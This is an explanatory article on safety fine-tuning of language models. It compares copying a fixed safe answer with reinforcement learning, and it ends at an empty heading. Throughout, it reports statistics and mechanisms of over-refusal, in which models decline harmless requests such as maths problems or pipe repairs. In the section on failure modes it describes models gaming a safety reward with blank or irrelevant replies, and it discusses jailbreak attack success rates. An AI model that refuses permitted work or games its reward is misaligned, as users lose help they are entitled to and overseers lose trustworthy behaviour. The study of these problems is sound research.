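# Reference answers and exploration in safety fine-tuning: how closely a model should follow one safe response

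## Safety fine-tuning, reference answers and exploration

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to decline requests for harmful help while still answering other requests. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, some of it unsafe, and after this stage the model will often write a threatening letter as readily as a friendly one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. It adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine the token probabilities, to make some answers more likely and others less.

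Developers can fine-tune a model for safety by training it to copy a fixed safe answer, or by letting it try its own answers and rewarding the safe ones. A model that copies too closely tends to refuse harmless questions and fail on unfamiliar ones. Trial and error may produce no safe answers for the model to learn from, or it may teach the model to earn the reward without helping anyone. Some recent methods combine the two approaches, but how closely the model should follow the fixed answer remains an open question.

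Researchers describe the model as a *policy*: a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a prompt. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the policy π gives

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so when training makes one answer more likely, the others become less likely overall. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt also affects its answers to similar ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models came to reject more than 90% of harmful prompts. Rejection of harmless prompts that looked harmful rose at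 the same time, to more than 20%. Even for ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the smallest model's probability of refusing reached about 10% during the early and middle part of training.

### A text to copy and a score to earn

A *reference answer* is a fixed text that a person or a stronger model writes in advance. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises its probability token by token. This is *off-policy* learning, because the text doesn't come from the current model. In *exploration*, the model samples its own varied answers during training, called *rollouts*, and a scorer, usually another model, grades them. Reinforcement learning (RL) then raises the probability of the rollouts that scored well, which is *on-policy* learning because the current model has just produced them.

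A reference answer gives the full text of one safe answer but no information about any other. A score can apply to any answer, but it is only a number, and the model gets scores only for answers it produces.

This matters more for safety than for the subjects where RL on a model's own attempts has worked best. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, point out that a mathematics problem usually has a single correct answer, whereas a harmful request has many harmless responses. All of these earn a high safety score, so the score does little to distinguish a thoughtful response from an empty one. They first train the model to imitate about 3,600 examples, then train it with rewards on its own samples.

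### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks for help finding the new address of a former partner who has cut off contact. A real policy spreads its probability over a vast number of texts, but this example uses four answers to represent the main kinds, which makes these differences easier to calculate.

| Answer | Content | Probability | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | A short refusal; this is the reference answer | 0.4 | Yes |
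| E | A refusal with reasons: tracing someone who has broken off contact can put that person in danger | 0.2 | Yes |
| H | Safe partial help: no address, but an explanation of how a lawyer or a court can pass on legal papers | 0.2 | Yes |
| U | An unsafe answer: instructions for tracing the person | 0.2 | No |

The policy answers safely with probability 0.8. Suppose training reduces U's probability to zero. It could move all the probability to R, or it could divide U's 0.2 among the safe answers in proportion to their current probabilities, which gives 0.5 to R and 0.25 each to E and H. Both outcomes are equally harmless, but they differ in *entropy*, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability (the sum of −p log₂ p over the answers). Entropy falls from 1.92 bits to 1.5 in the proportional case and to zero when only R remains.

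Training that compares the model with R alone ranks the all-R outcome higher, though harmlessness is no reason to prefer it. One reference answer is an incomplete target because R, E and H are all acceptable, and H is plainly the most useful for a parent with a custody case. A developer might still want R every time, since a uniform refusal is predictable and easy to check, and there may be no safe partial help to offer for the most dangerous requests. But that is a separate decision about the kind of answer the developer wants, and a developer who trains on one answer per prompt makes it implicitly.

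### Reference answer, reference policy and written policy

The vocabulary of the field invites confusion here, because a developer can hold a model to three different things whose names overlap.

The reference answer is a single text, R in the example, while a *reference policy* is the probability distribution over answers given by an earlier copy of the model. RL often keeps the new policy close to the reference policy with a KL penalty, which grows as the two move apart. If the earlier copy is the model in the table, the reference policy is the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Staying close to it helps preserve the probabilities of E and H, but also that of U.

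A *written policy* is a document of rules in ordinary language, such as "do not help anyone locate a private person who does not want to be found". R, E and H all comply with that rule and U breaks it, so the rule captures the boundary better than R does. But the policy contains no probabilities or example answer, so someone has to turn it into reference answers or instructions for a scorer before it can be used in training. Kim and colleagues note that in some proprietary work, models were trained on explicit guidelines with RL, but the details were not disclosed.

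In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the model towards a safe reference answer on harmful prompts. On benign prompts, they add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference policy, which is the model as it was before safety training. This division makes sense because the earlier model was already helpful with ordinary requests, and the training has to change its behaviour on harmful ones.

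### Measuring harm and over-refusal

Tests of safety training need harmful prompts, harmless prompts and a judge. The main measure is usually the *harmful response rate*, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully. For prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, this measure is called the *attack success rate*.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench*, of which 400 use only text and the rest include images. They had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote the behaviours by hand, guided by this summary. For most behaviours, the benchmark uses a trained classifier to check whether the model's output carries out the behaviour.

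Usage policies also shaped the 313 forbidden prompts of Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which cover six categories of harm. Their scorer grades how much harmful help an answer contains:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent answer therefore scores close to zero even if it contains no refusal. Older judges often just searched for phrases of refusal. In the four-answer example such a judge would pass R and E and count both H and U as harmful, for a measured rate of 40% when the true one is 20%. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and their own rubric by 0.01.

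Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that measured harm rates change greatly with the judge and with how many answers testers sample per prompt. In the example, one draw from the policy gives U with probability 0.2, but ten draws give at least one U with probability 0.89.

*Over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request, needs its own tests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts. It distinguishes full refusal from partial refusal, in which the model both declines and answers. Meta's Llama 2, as first released with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%.

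By 2024 the test had become easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the 250 questions properly, and they built a larger set: 80,000 safe prompts that models may refuse, about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic ones to identify models that answer everything. The hard set contains only prompts that several leading models had already refused, so its refusal rates are useful for comparing models but are higher than an ordinary user would see. Cui and colleagues also call refusal "a false binary", since a model can respond without refusing and without giving the harmful content, as H does.

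*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) tests both errors on the same kind of prompt. Its WildJailbreak collection has 262,000 training pairs covering harmful and benign requests, each in a direct and a disguised form. The test sets contain 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised benign ones.

A harmful response rate means little without an over-refusal rate because the easiest way to lower it is to refuse everything. Röttger and colleagues note that such a model would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Training experiments also show this trade-off. In the table below, DirectRefusal is a form of SFT on refusals, and Beacon is the method of Chen and colleagues that combines exploration with reference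 answers.

| Model and safety training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, none added | 53.99% | 0.40% | Chen and colleagues |
| The same, DirectRefusal | 0.64% | 50.00% | Chen and colleagues |
| The same, Beacon | 0.64% | 0.40% | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful WildJailbreak prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | Jiang and colleagues |
| The same, all four types of prompt | 1.7% | 1.6% | Jiang and colleagues |

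The first three rows use StrongREJECT's prompts to measure harm (with a different judge, Llama-Guard-3) and XSTest's safe questions to measure over-refusal; the last two use the WildJailbreak test sets. DirectRefusal and Beacon are indistinguishable on the harm column alone, but one of them refuses half of a set of safe questions.

The choice of harmless test prompts also affects whether excessive refusal is detected. On XSTest's safe questions, the Llama 2 model trained only on harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused 10.0%, against 8.8% for the model trained on all four types of prompt, so this test alone would have shown almost no problem. The model refused too often on disguised benign prompts, the harmless prompts that most resembled its training data.

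### Over-anchoring and under-grounding

These measures make it possible to define the two opposite failures by their observable signs. *Over-anchoring* means following a reference answer so closely that the model stops producing other good answers or loses the ability to judge new cases. Its signs are over-refusal, failure on new kinds of prompt, and less varied answers. *Under-grounding* means exploring with too little guidance about what a safe answer looks like. Harmful answers then persist through training, or the model earns reward in ways its designers did not want.

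The DirectRefusal model shows two signs of over-anchoring. It refused half of XSTest's safe questions but still gave harmful answers to 32.39% of HarmBench's prompts, so it had learned to refuse often without learning when to refuse. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained only on direct requests gave harmful answers to 1.9% of HarmBench's direct prompts and 57.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised ones. This gap is limited evidence of over-anchoring, because a narrow choice of training prompts could produce it even if the model followed the reference answers loosely.

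A loss of variety is also ambiguous evidence on its own. Röttger and colleagues noticed that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used the same one-sentence apology, while other models gave longer, more varied refusals. Yet of all the models they tested, GPT-4 best balanced answering safe prompts with refusing unsafe ones.

In an example of too little grounding, Chen and colleagues trained models without reference answers, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL method that scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. Qwen3-8B's harmful response rate on HarmBench fell only from 35.05% to 27.74%. In a preliminary study with harmful prompts, they also found that the unsafe answers grew more diverse as training went on. Variety can therefore rise because a model has found new kinds of unsafe answers, so neither high nor low entropy is enough to show whether training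 is working.

A model that games its reward can end up behaving much like one anchored too closely to reference answers. When Kim and colleagues rewarded safety on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers became short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. An unconditional refusal, an irrelevant remark and a blank response all count as safe under such a reward. Chen and colleagues measured something similar on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where GRPO without reference answers ended with 25.6% over-refusal on XSTest. A model may refuse too much because it was trained to copy refusals or because refusing was the easiest way to get rewarded, and telling these causes apart requires examining the training data and the rollouts as well as the finished model.

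## What happens when a model imitates one safe answer

Some over-refusal follows directly from the arithmetic of SFT. For a prompt x and a reference answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, SFT minimises the loss

L = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

The loss is zero when the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The formula includes no other answer, so two models that give the reference answer the same probability have the same loss, even if one would otherwise offer safe help and the other would explain how to commit a crime.

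### How the loss moves probability

A network scores each answer it could choose, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each training step moves the scores in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This raises the reference answer's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's own probability.

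The example of the former partner's address shows the effect if we treat each of the four answers as a single option with its own score. The last column gives the probabilities after we add each push once to the score of its answer.

| Answer | Probability before | Push on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, the short refusal (reference) | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.597 |
| E, the refusal with reasons | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.134 |
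| H, safe partial help | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.134 |
| U, the unsafe answer | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.134 |

The unsafe answer has become less likely, but both safe alternatives have dropped by exactly the same amount. The size of a push depends only on how likely an answer already is. If the model had started with the helpful answer (H) at 0.35 and the unsafe answer (U) at 0.05, the push against H would have been seven times as strong as the push against U.

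The pushes fade as R becomes more likely, and once R has a probability of 0.95, its push is 0.05. A developer who stops early therefore leaves some probability on E and H, but also on U. Adding a second reference answer helps more. When a prompt has several references, the average push on an answer is its share of the references minus its probability, so a developer who uses R and H equally often trains the model towards a probability of 0.5 for each. The probability of E still goes to zero because E isn't one of the references.

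Real training applies these pushes one token at a time, so it suppresses some alternatives less than others. If R and E both open with "I can't help with that", their probabilities rise together until their texts diverge. H probably opens differently, so it loses probability from the first word, as does U. SFT on refusals may therefore preserve some variety among refusals while suppressing safe help.

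### Refusal triggers

Each training update also changes the model's answers to prompts outside the training set. Lu and colleagues approximate this effect as proportional to K(x′, x), which measures how similar the network's gradients are for the training prompt x and another prompt x′. They tracked K during fine-tuning for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look toxic and 25 ordinary ones. K between the toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes started high and stayed roughly constant. Training on refusals therefore made the model more likely to refuse both groups without teaching it to tell them apart. To address this, Lu and colleagues add a training stage that separates the network's internal representations of the two groups before it learns to refuse.

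Similar gradients don't identify which features of a prompt the model has learned to associate with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for these features in the wording of the training prompts. One of their examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but SFT pairs the refusal with the entire request, including harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Xue and colleagues call these phrases *refusal triggers*.

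To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o make each harmful training prompt harmless with as few changes as possible, then write three more rewordings, each less similar to the original. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses, declined 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before safety training. After SFT on refusals alone, it declined all of them and 96.4% of the most distant rewordings. Because the model was refusing nearly everything, this result is weak evidence about particular triggers. A second run is more informative because it gave 80% of the weight to ordinary instructions with helpful answers. This model refused 71.4% of the closest rewrites and 45.4% of the most distant. It refused more often when a prompt more closely resembled the harmful training prompts, which is consistent with the trigger account.

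The same account suggests a simple remedy, training the model to answer the harmless rewrites. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They repeated the comparison with RL, using a rule-based reward and a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The table gives refusal rates on four sets of harmless prompts, then the rate of harmful answers on SorryBench, a set of 450 harmful requests.

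| Test | Before training | SFT, Alpaca | SFT, rewrites | RL, Alpaca | RL, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless prompts | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Koala, general questions | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SorryBench, harmful answers | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

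With Alpaca as the harmless data, the SFT model refused almost every school mathematics problem. The 248 rewrites nearly eliminated these refusals but increased harmful answers. On most tests, refusal of harmless prompts after SFT stayed well above the level before training, including 59.2% against 16.8% on OR-Bench's hard set. These figures don't support Xue and colleagues' statement that their method brings refusal below that level.

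The RL runs also over-refuse. With Alpaca, RL raised refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts almost as much as SFT did, but it barely affected general questions and did not affect mathematics. So a model can learn to over-refuse borderline prompts without a fixed reference answer, although training on one damaged performance across a much wider range of prompts. The KL penalty may explain part of this difference, since it discourages changes to answers that wouldn't increase the reward. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which is reasonable for a model trained on stock refusals but would miss evasive answers that don't apologise.

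### Refusals in the first words

Imitation also limits where in a response a model learns to refuse. Each term in the SFT loss trains the model to predict the next token of the reference answer from the tokens before it. If that answer starts with "I'm sorry", the model learns to start with those words and then to continue a text that already contains an apology. It gets no practice at stopping halfway through a harmful answer, because the training data contains no half-written harmful answers.

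In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. They found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, and they linked this to several kinds of attack. One of their proposals was a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the model's probabilities at those early positions.

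Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, tested models with six types of attack and found that a model that didn't refuse within the first five tokens almost never refused later. Llama 3 8B refused within the first five tokens in 478 of 800 cases and later in only two. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and two.

Decoupled refusal training adds the missing practice in switching from a harmful answer to a safe one. Its training data includes both a safe and a harmful answer to each of 3,000 harmful requests. In one part of the training, the model sees the beginning of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and learns to continue with the safe one. In the other, it learns to assign a high probability to the word "sorry" after every token of the harmful answer. The harmful text serves only as context, so the model is not trained to write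 it.

On Llama 3 70B, the average attack success rate fell from 70.6% with ordinary safety tuning to 8.8%, while the average score on three tests of helpfulness barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4. Most of the drop came from the part that trains "sorry" at every position. On the four attacks that need no access to the model's internals, average success was 63.6% with ordinary tuning, 55.8% with only the switch to a safe answer, and 17.6% with only the "sorry" training.

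The method also caused a large rise in over-refusal, which ordinary helpfulness tests hadn't shown. On XSTest, the model's rate of unnecessary refusal rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. The SFT gradient would lead one to expect this, because the method trains the same word as the correct next token at thousands of additional positions. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 borderline examples to the training data, the rate fell to 18.0%, while attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. They took those examples from XSTest and tested on the rest of it, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with XSTest's style of question. The final rate is also about the same as with ordinary tuning, so the borderline examples removed only the over-refusal that the method had added.

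Deeper refusals therefore don't make a model better at deciding what to refuse. Xue and colleagues' results also suggest this. They trained Llama 2 with a version of Qi and colleagues' approach, in which each refusal follows a few words of apparent agreement. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard set rose from 4.9% to 99.9%.

Some evidence suggests that a model can still recognise harm later in an answer, but that training has not connected this ability to refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at different depths of an answer and examined the network's internal state at those tokens. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answer grew longer. The difference was much clearer at these tokens than in the surrounding text, which may be why the model makes so little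 use of it as it writes.

### How much reference data to use

If a little imitation teaches refusal and a lot teaches blanket refusal, there should be a useful amount in between. The classic estimate comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which found that a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the instruction data, made models such as the original LLaMA substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many demonstrations, the models refused safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. Newer models seem to face the same trade-off, since Lu and colleagues' models over-refused when refusals made up just under 5% of the data.

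Later studies report very different percentages, largely because they add the safety data at different stages. Bianchi et al. and Lu et al. added refusals while teaching a base model to follow instructions. Other researchers add safety data while fine-tuning an already safe model for an unrelated task, such as mathematics, to preserve its existing refusals. A third group gives the model a separate round of safety training.

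Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, added safety examples, most of them written by the model itself, to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. They varied the share of safety examples from zero to 30% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In most cases, the rate of harmful answers fell and then rose as the share increased, and was lowest near 10%. On WildJailbreak, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 0.86% of the time after mathematics training with 10% safety data, and 8.07% of the time with 30%.

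The increase in harmfulness with more safety data is surprising. Fang and colleagues suggest that a large volume of synthetic examples adds noise that blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe. Their theory doesn't predict this rebound. It gives an upper limit on the loss of safety, and the only term in that limit that depends on the share of safety data shrinks as the share grows. They measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so the best share could easily be below 10% for a developer who also cares about over-refusal.

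The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also studied unrelated fine-tuning and found that randomly chosen safety data helped some combinations of model and task and harmed others. They then sorted harmful prompts by whether the model already refused them, and gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its reference answer. In all three models they tested, training on the prompts the model had answered unsafely led to fewer successful attacks than training on those it already refused.

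The gradient explains this. A refusal with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues used the finding to develop a selection method that compares the model's current answer with the reference answer in the network's internal representation. With safety data equal to 1% of the training set, Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate over seven tasks was 13.7% with this method, compared with 59.2% with random selection.

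In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data used in separate safety training for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers fixed, and added enough general data to make up 10% to 60% of the mixture. The model refused all the harmful test prompts with up to 30% general data, and slightly fewer above that. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. Menezes and colleagues place the best balance between 40% and 50% general data, and recommend 40%.

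These figures come from one training run per mixture, tested on only 16 harmful prompts and 34 harmless ones, so the rise at 60% amounts to two additional refusals. The steep fall before it, of nine refusals, is more convincing. In a larger test, the released model, trained with 48.3% general data, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

The percentages in these two studies also describe different things. With 40–50% general data, refusals still make up 42–51% of the Manacá mixture, well above the 30% share at which Fang and colleagues saw safety deteriorate. But Manacá had almost no safety training before this stage, while Fang and colleagues were trying to keep refusals their models had already learned. A developer can therefore infer very little about the right share for one purpose from the share that works for the other.

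Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of harmless examples most directly in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 answers from a model for each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and kept the prompts that produced both safe and harmful answers. They then ran SFT on the hardest half, with one of the model's own safe answers as the reference. In a second version, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like attacks. Both columns below use WildJailbreak's test prompts.

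| Model and training | Attack success rate | Refusal of disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| The same, harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| The same, with harmless prompts added | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no further training | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| The same, harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| The same, with harmless prompts added | 3.4% | 66.2% |

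Adding the harmless prompts reversed roughly half of the increase in refusals of harmless prompts on the larger model and a third on the smaller one, but raised attack success by two or three percentage points. Both models still refused far more harmless prompts than before fine-tuning. Training the 8B model on a similar number of ordinary harmless prompts, with no harmful ones, raised refusal of disguised harmless prompts by only ten percentage points, so most of the increase came from the harmful prompts and their reference answers.

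Gupta and colleagues also tried a random half of the eligible prompts instead of the hardest half. With harmless prompts mixed in, this lowered the 8B model's refusal rate on disguised harmless prompts from 49.0% to 30.0%, but raised attack success from 5.1% to 7.9%. Models learn more from each hard example, as Zhang and colleagues found, but they also learn to over-refuse.

Developers should probably worry less about the exact share of refusals than about which harmless prompts accompany them. Xue and colleagues' 248 rewrites reduced over-refusal more than 22,000 general instructions did because they covered the prompts that refusal was spreading to.

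### Adding a rejected answer

SFT pushes down H and U alike because the loss has no information about which is unsafe. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) supplies some of it. Each training example contains a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, and the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log π(w | x)/π₀(w | x) − log π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)]).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The bracket is the *margin*, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. A larger margin means a lower loss, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change in the margin.

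In the four-answer example, suppose R is the preferred answer and U the rejected one. The preferred part pushes as SFT does, the rejected part pushes the opposite way, and the terms for everything else cancel. Apart from a common factor, R gets +1, U gets −1, and E and H get 0. This looks like a clear improvement on SFT, since the safe alternatives lose only the probability that R takes from them as it becomes more likely.

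The weakness is that the loss depends on the difference between two changes. Suppose the probability of R falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while that of U falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The preferred answer has become less likely, yet the margin has grown and the loss has fallen. The 0.25 of probability that R and U lost has gone to other answers. That would be harmless if E and H were the only other answers, but a real model can give countless others, many of them unsafe.

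Razin and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can be severe. When they trained a model to refuse unsafe prompts, probability sometimes moved from the preferred refusals to answers with the opposite meaning, and the model became less safe. They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers are too similar. If both answers are refusals, for example, lowering the probability of the worse one also lowers the probability of whatever the two share, which is mostly the act of refusing. They devised a score for how similar the two answers are in the network's internal representation, and removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of safety.

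Later work has focused on where the probability goes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Lu and colleagues' type of analysis from SFT to DPO, which also works by changing the log-probabilities of given texts. The cancellation in the four-answer example fails in real text because, once the two answers diverge, each token of the rejected answer follows a context that the preferred answer doesn't share. At those positions, DPO only pushes the rejected token down. Pushing down one token raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely one gains most. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this as the *squeezing effect*, in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one the model was already most confident about. If that response is harmful, training against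 a different harmful text may make it more likely.

The squeezing is worst for rejected answers that the model would almost never have written. SFT's push toward a reference answer fades as the model learns it, but the push against a rejected answer is 1 minus its probability, so it approaches full strength as the answer becomes less likely. DPO scales both pushes down as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, found that this often doesn't reduce the push against such easy examples enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the squeezing to updates on rejected answers, and reduces it with a training method that avoids directions in which the loss curves sharply.

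Rejected answers have an advantage in addressing the problem of refusals in the first words, because a harmful rejected answer supplies training at every position of a harmful text, which a reference refusal can't do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 for a version of DPO that introduces its training pairs in stages, against 3.3 for standard DPO. Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on their own safe and harmful answers. It reduced the success of most of the six attacks but had no effect on one, and their "sorry" training worked better against all six.

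Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times over two generations of their model, and none of the attempts made the model stop complying with harmful requests. The first used pairs from an existing Portuguese collection, the second used pairs the model had generated itself, and the third used about 28,400 pairs from other developers. In the second attempt, the model ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one for nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of the 16 harmful test prompts and complied with all four of the training prompts the researchers checked.

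Likelihood displacement can't explain that failure. Some of the analyses that *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* reviews conclude that DPO inevitably makes the preferred answer less likely, but in Menezes and colleagues' training run the preferred answers became more likely. Their log records a reward of +0.85 for these answers, and in DPO this reward is β times the change in log-probability. With β at 0.1, the preferred refusals had become about 5,000 times more likely on average (the exponential of 8.5). A specific text of several sentences can gain that much and still be extremely improbable. Menezes and colleagues argue that the margin compares two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it chooses when it writes freely, and at that token compliance was still the most likely choice. They eventually got refusals by using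 SFT, and they advise developers to judge DPO by the answers a model generates, because the margin can be perfect even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

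## What the reference answer contains

SFT raises the probability of whatever text the developer supplies, and the choice of text affects what the model learns about other prompts. For the request to find a former partner's address, the reference could be the short refusal (R), the refusal with reasons (E) or the safe partial help (H). All three are harmless, but a developer who pairs R with hundreds of harmful prompts trains the model on hundreds of near-identical openings that don't refer to the request. E and H both connect the answer to the prompt, because E describes the danger of tracing someone who has broken off contact and H explains what a lawyer or a court can do.

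### Refusal statements and reasons

Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) separated two parts of a typical safety reference answer, the formulaic statement (such as "I'm unable to assist with that request") and the reasons for refusing. They took 256 harmful prompts with safe answers from Bianchi and colleagues' collection and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each answer in several forms. They then fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each form, together with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions. The prompts were the same each time, so differences between the fine-tuned versions of a base model should come from the reference text.

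The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The safe questions in XSTest and the prompts in OKTest look alarming but are harmless, so the model should answer them. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain direct harmful requests, which it should not answer.

| Reference text for harmful prompts | XSTest, answered | OKTest, answered | AdvBench, answered | MaliciousInstruct, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
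| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Statement, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

When the reference answers contained only reasons, the model answered 71% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 39% when a refusal statement came before the same reasons. Length doesn't explain the gap. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to their first sentence, which made them about as long as the refusal statements, the model answered 74%.

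The order of the parts matters because when a model is trained to open with a refusal, its first word determines whether it refuses or answers, before it has written any reasons. The entropy of the first token fits this account. On AdvBench, it was 0.04 after training with the refusal first and 1.11 after training on reasons alone, so the refusal-first model opened almost every reply to a harmful prompt in the same way. On XSTest's harmless questions, it was 0.25 and 0.84, which suggests that the fixed opening had spread to them.

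Even a fixed opening that contains no refusal has this effect. The model whose safety references began with "Thank you for asking!" answered only 44% of XSTest's safe questions. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty. This is probably because a warning always followed the phrase in the safety examples, so a warning became the most probable continuation.

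Reasons help most when they refer to the request. For a prompt about making counterfeit money, one version of the reference answer mentioned counterfeiting, and another warned only about "this kind of behavior". Mentioning the specific request raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 66% to 80%. When the user asks for a former partner's address, "tracing someone who has cut off contact can put them in danger" would therefore be a better reference than "such requests can cause harm".

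Removing the refusal statements from the references seems to reduce safety only slightly. The share of MaliciousInstruct's harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2% to 6%, or from 0% to 2% with GPT-5.1 as the judge. On four other sets of harmful prompts, including disguised ones, the model answered an average of 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on statements with reasons. The benefit for harmless prompts also held in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B answered 79% of XSTest's safe questions after training on reasons alone, and 42% after training on both.

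Giving reasons is still not enough to eliminate over-refusal. Even the version that named the request left a fifth of XSTest's safe questions without a proper answer. A reply that explains why something is dangerous but doesn't decline to help may also leave a user unsure whether to ask again, and a developer could reasonably consider that a defect.

### Varied openings

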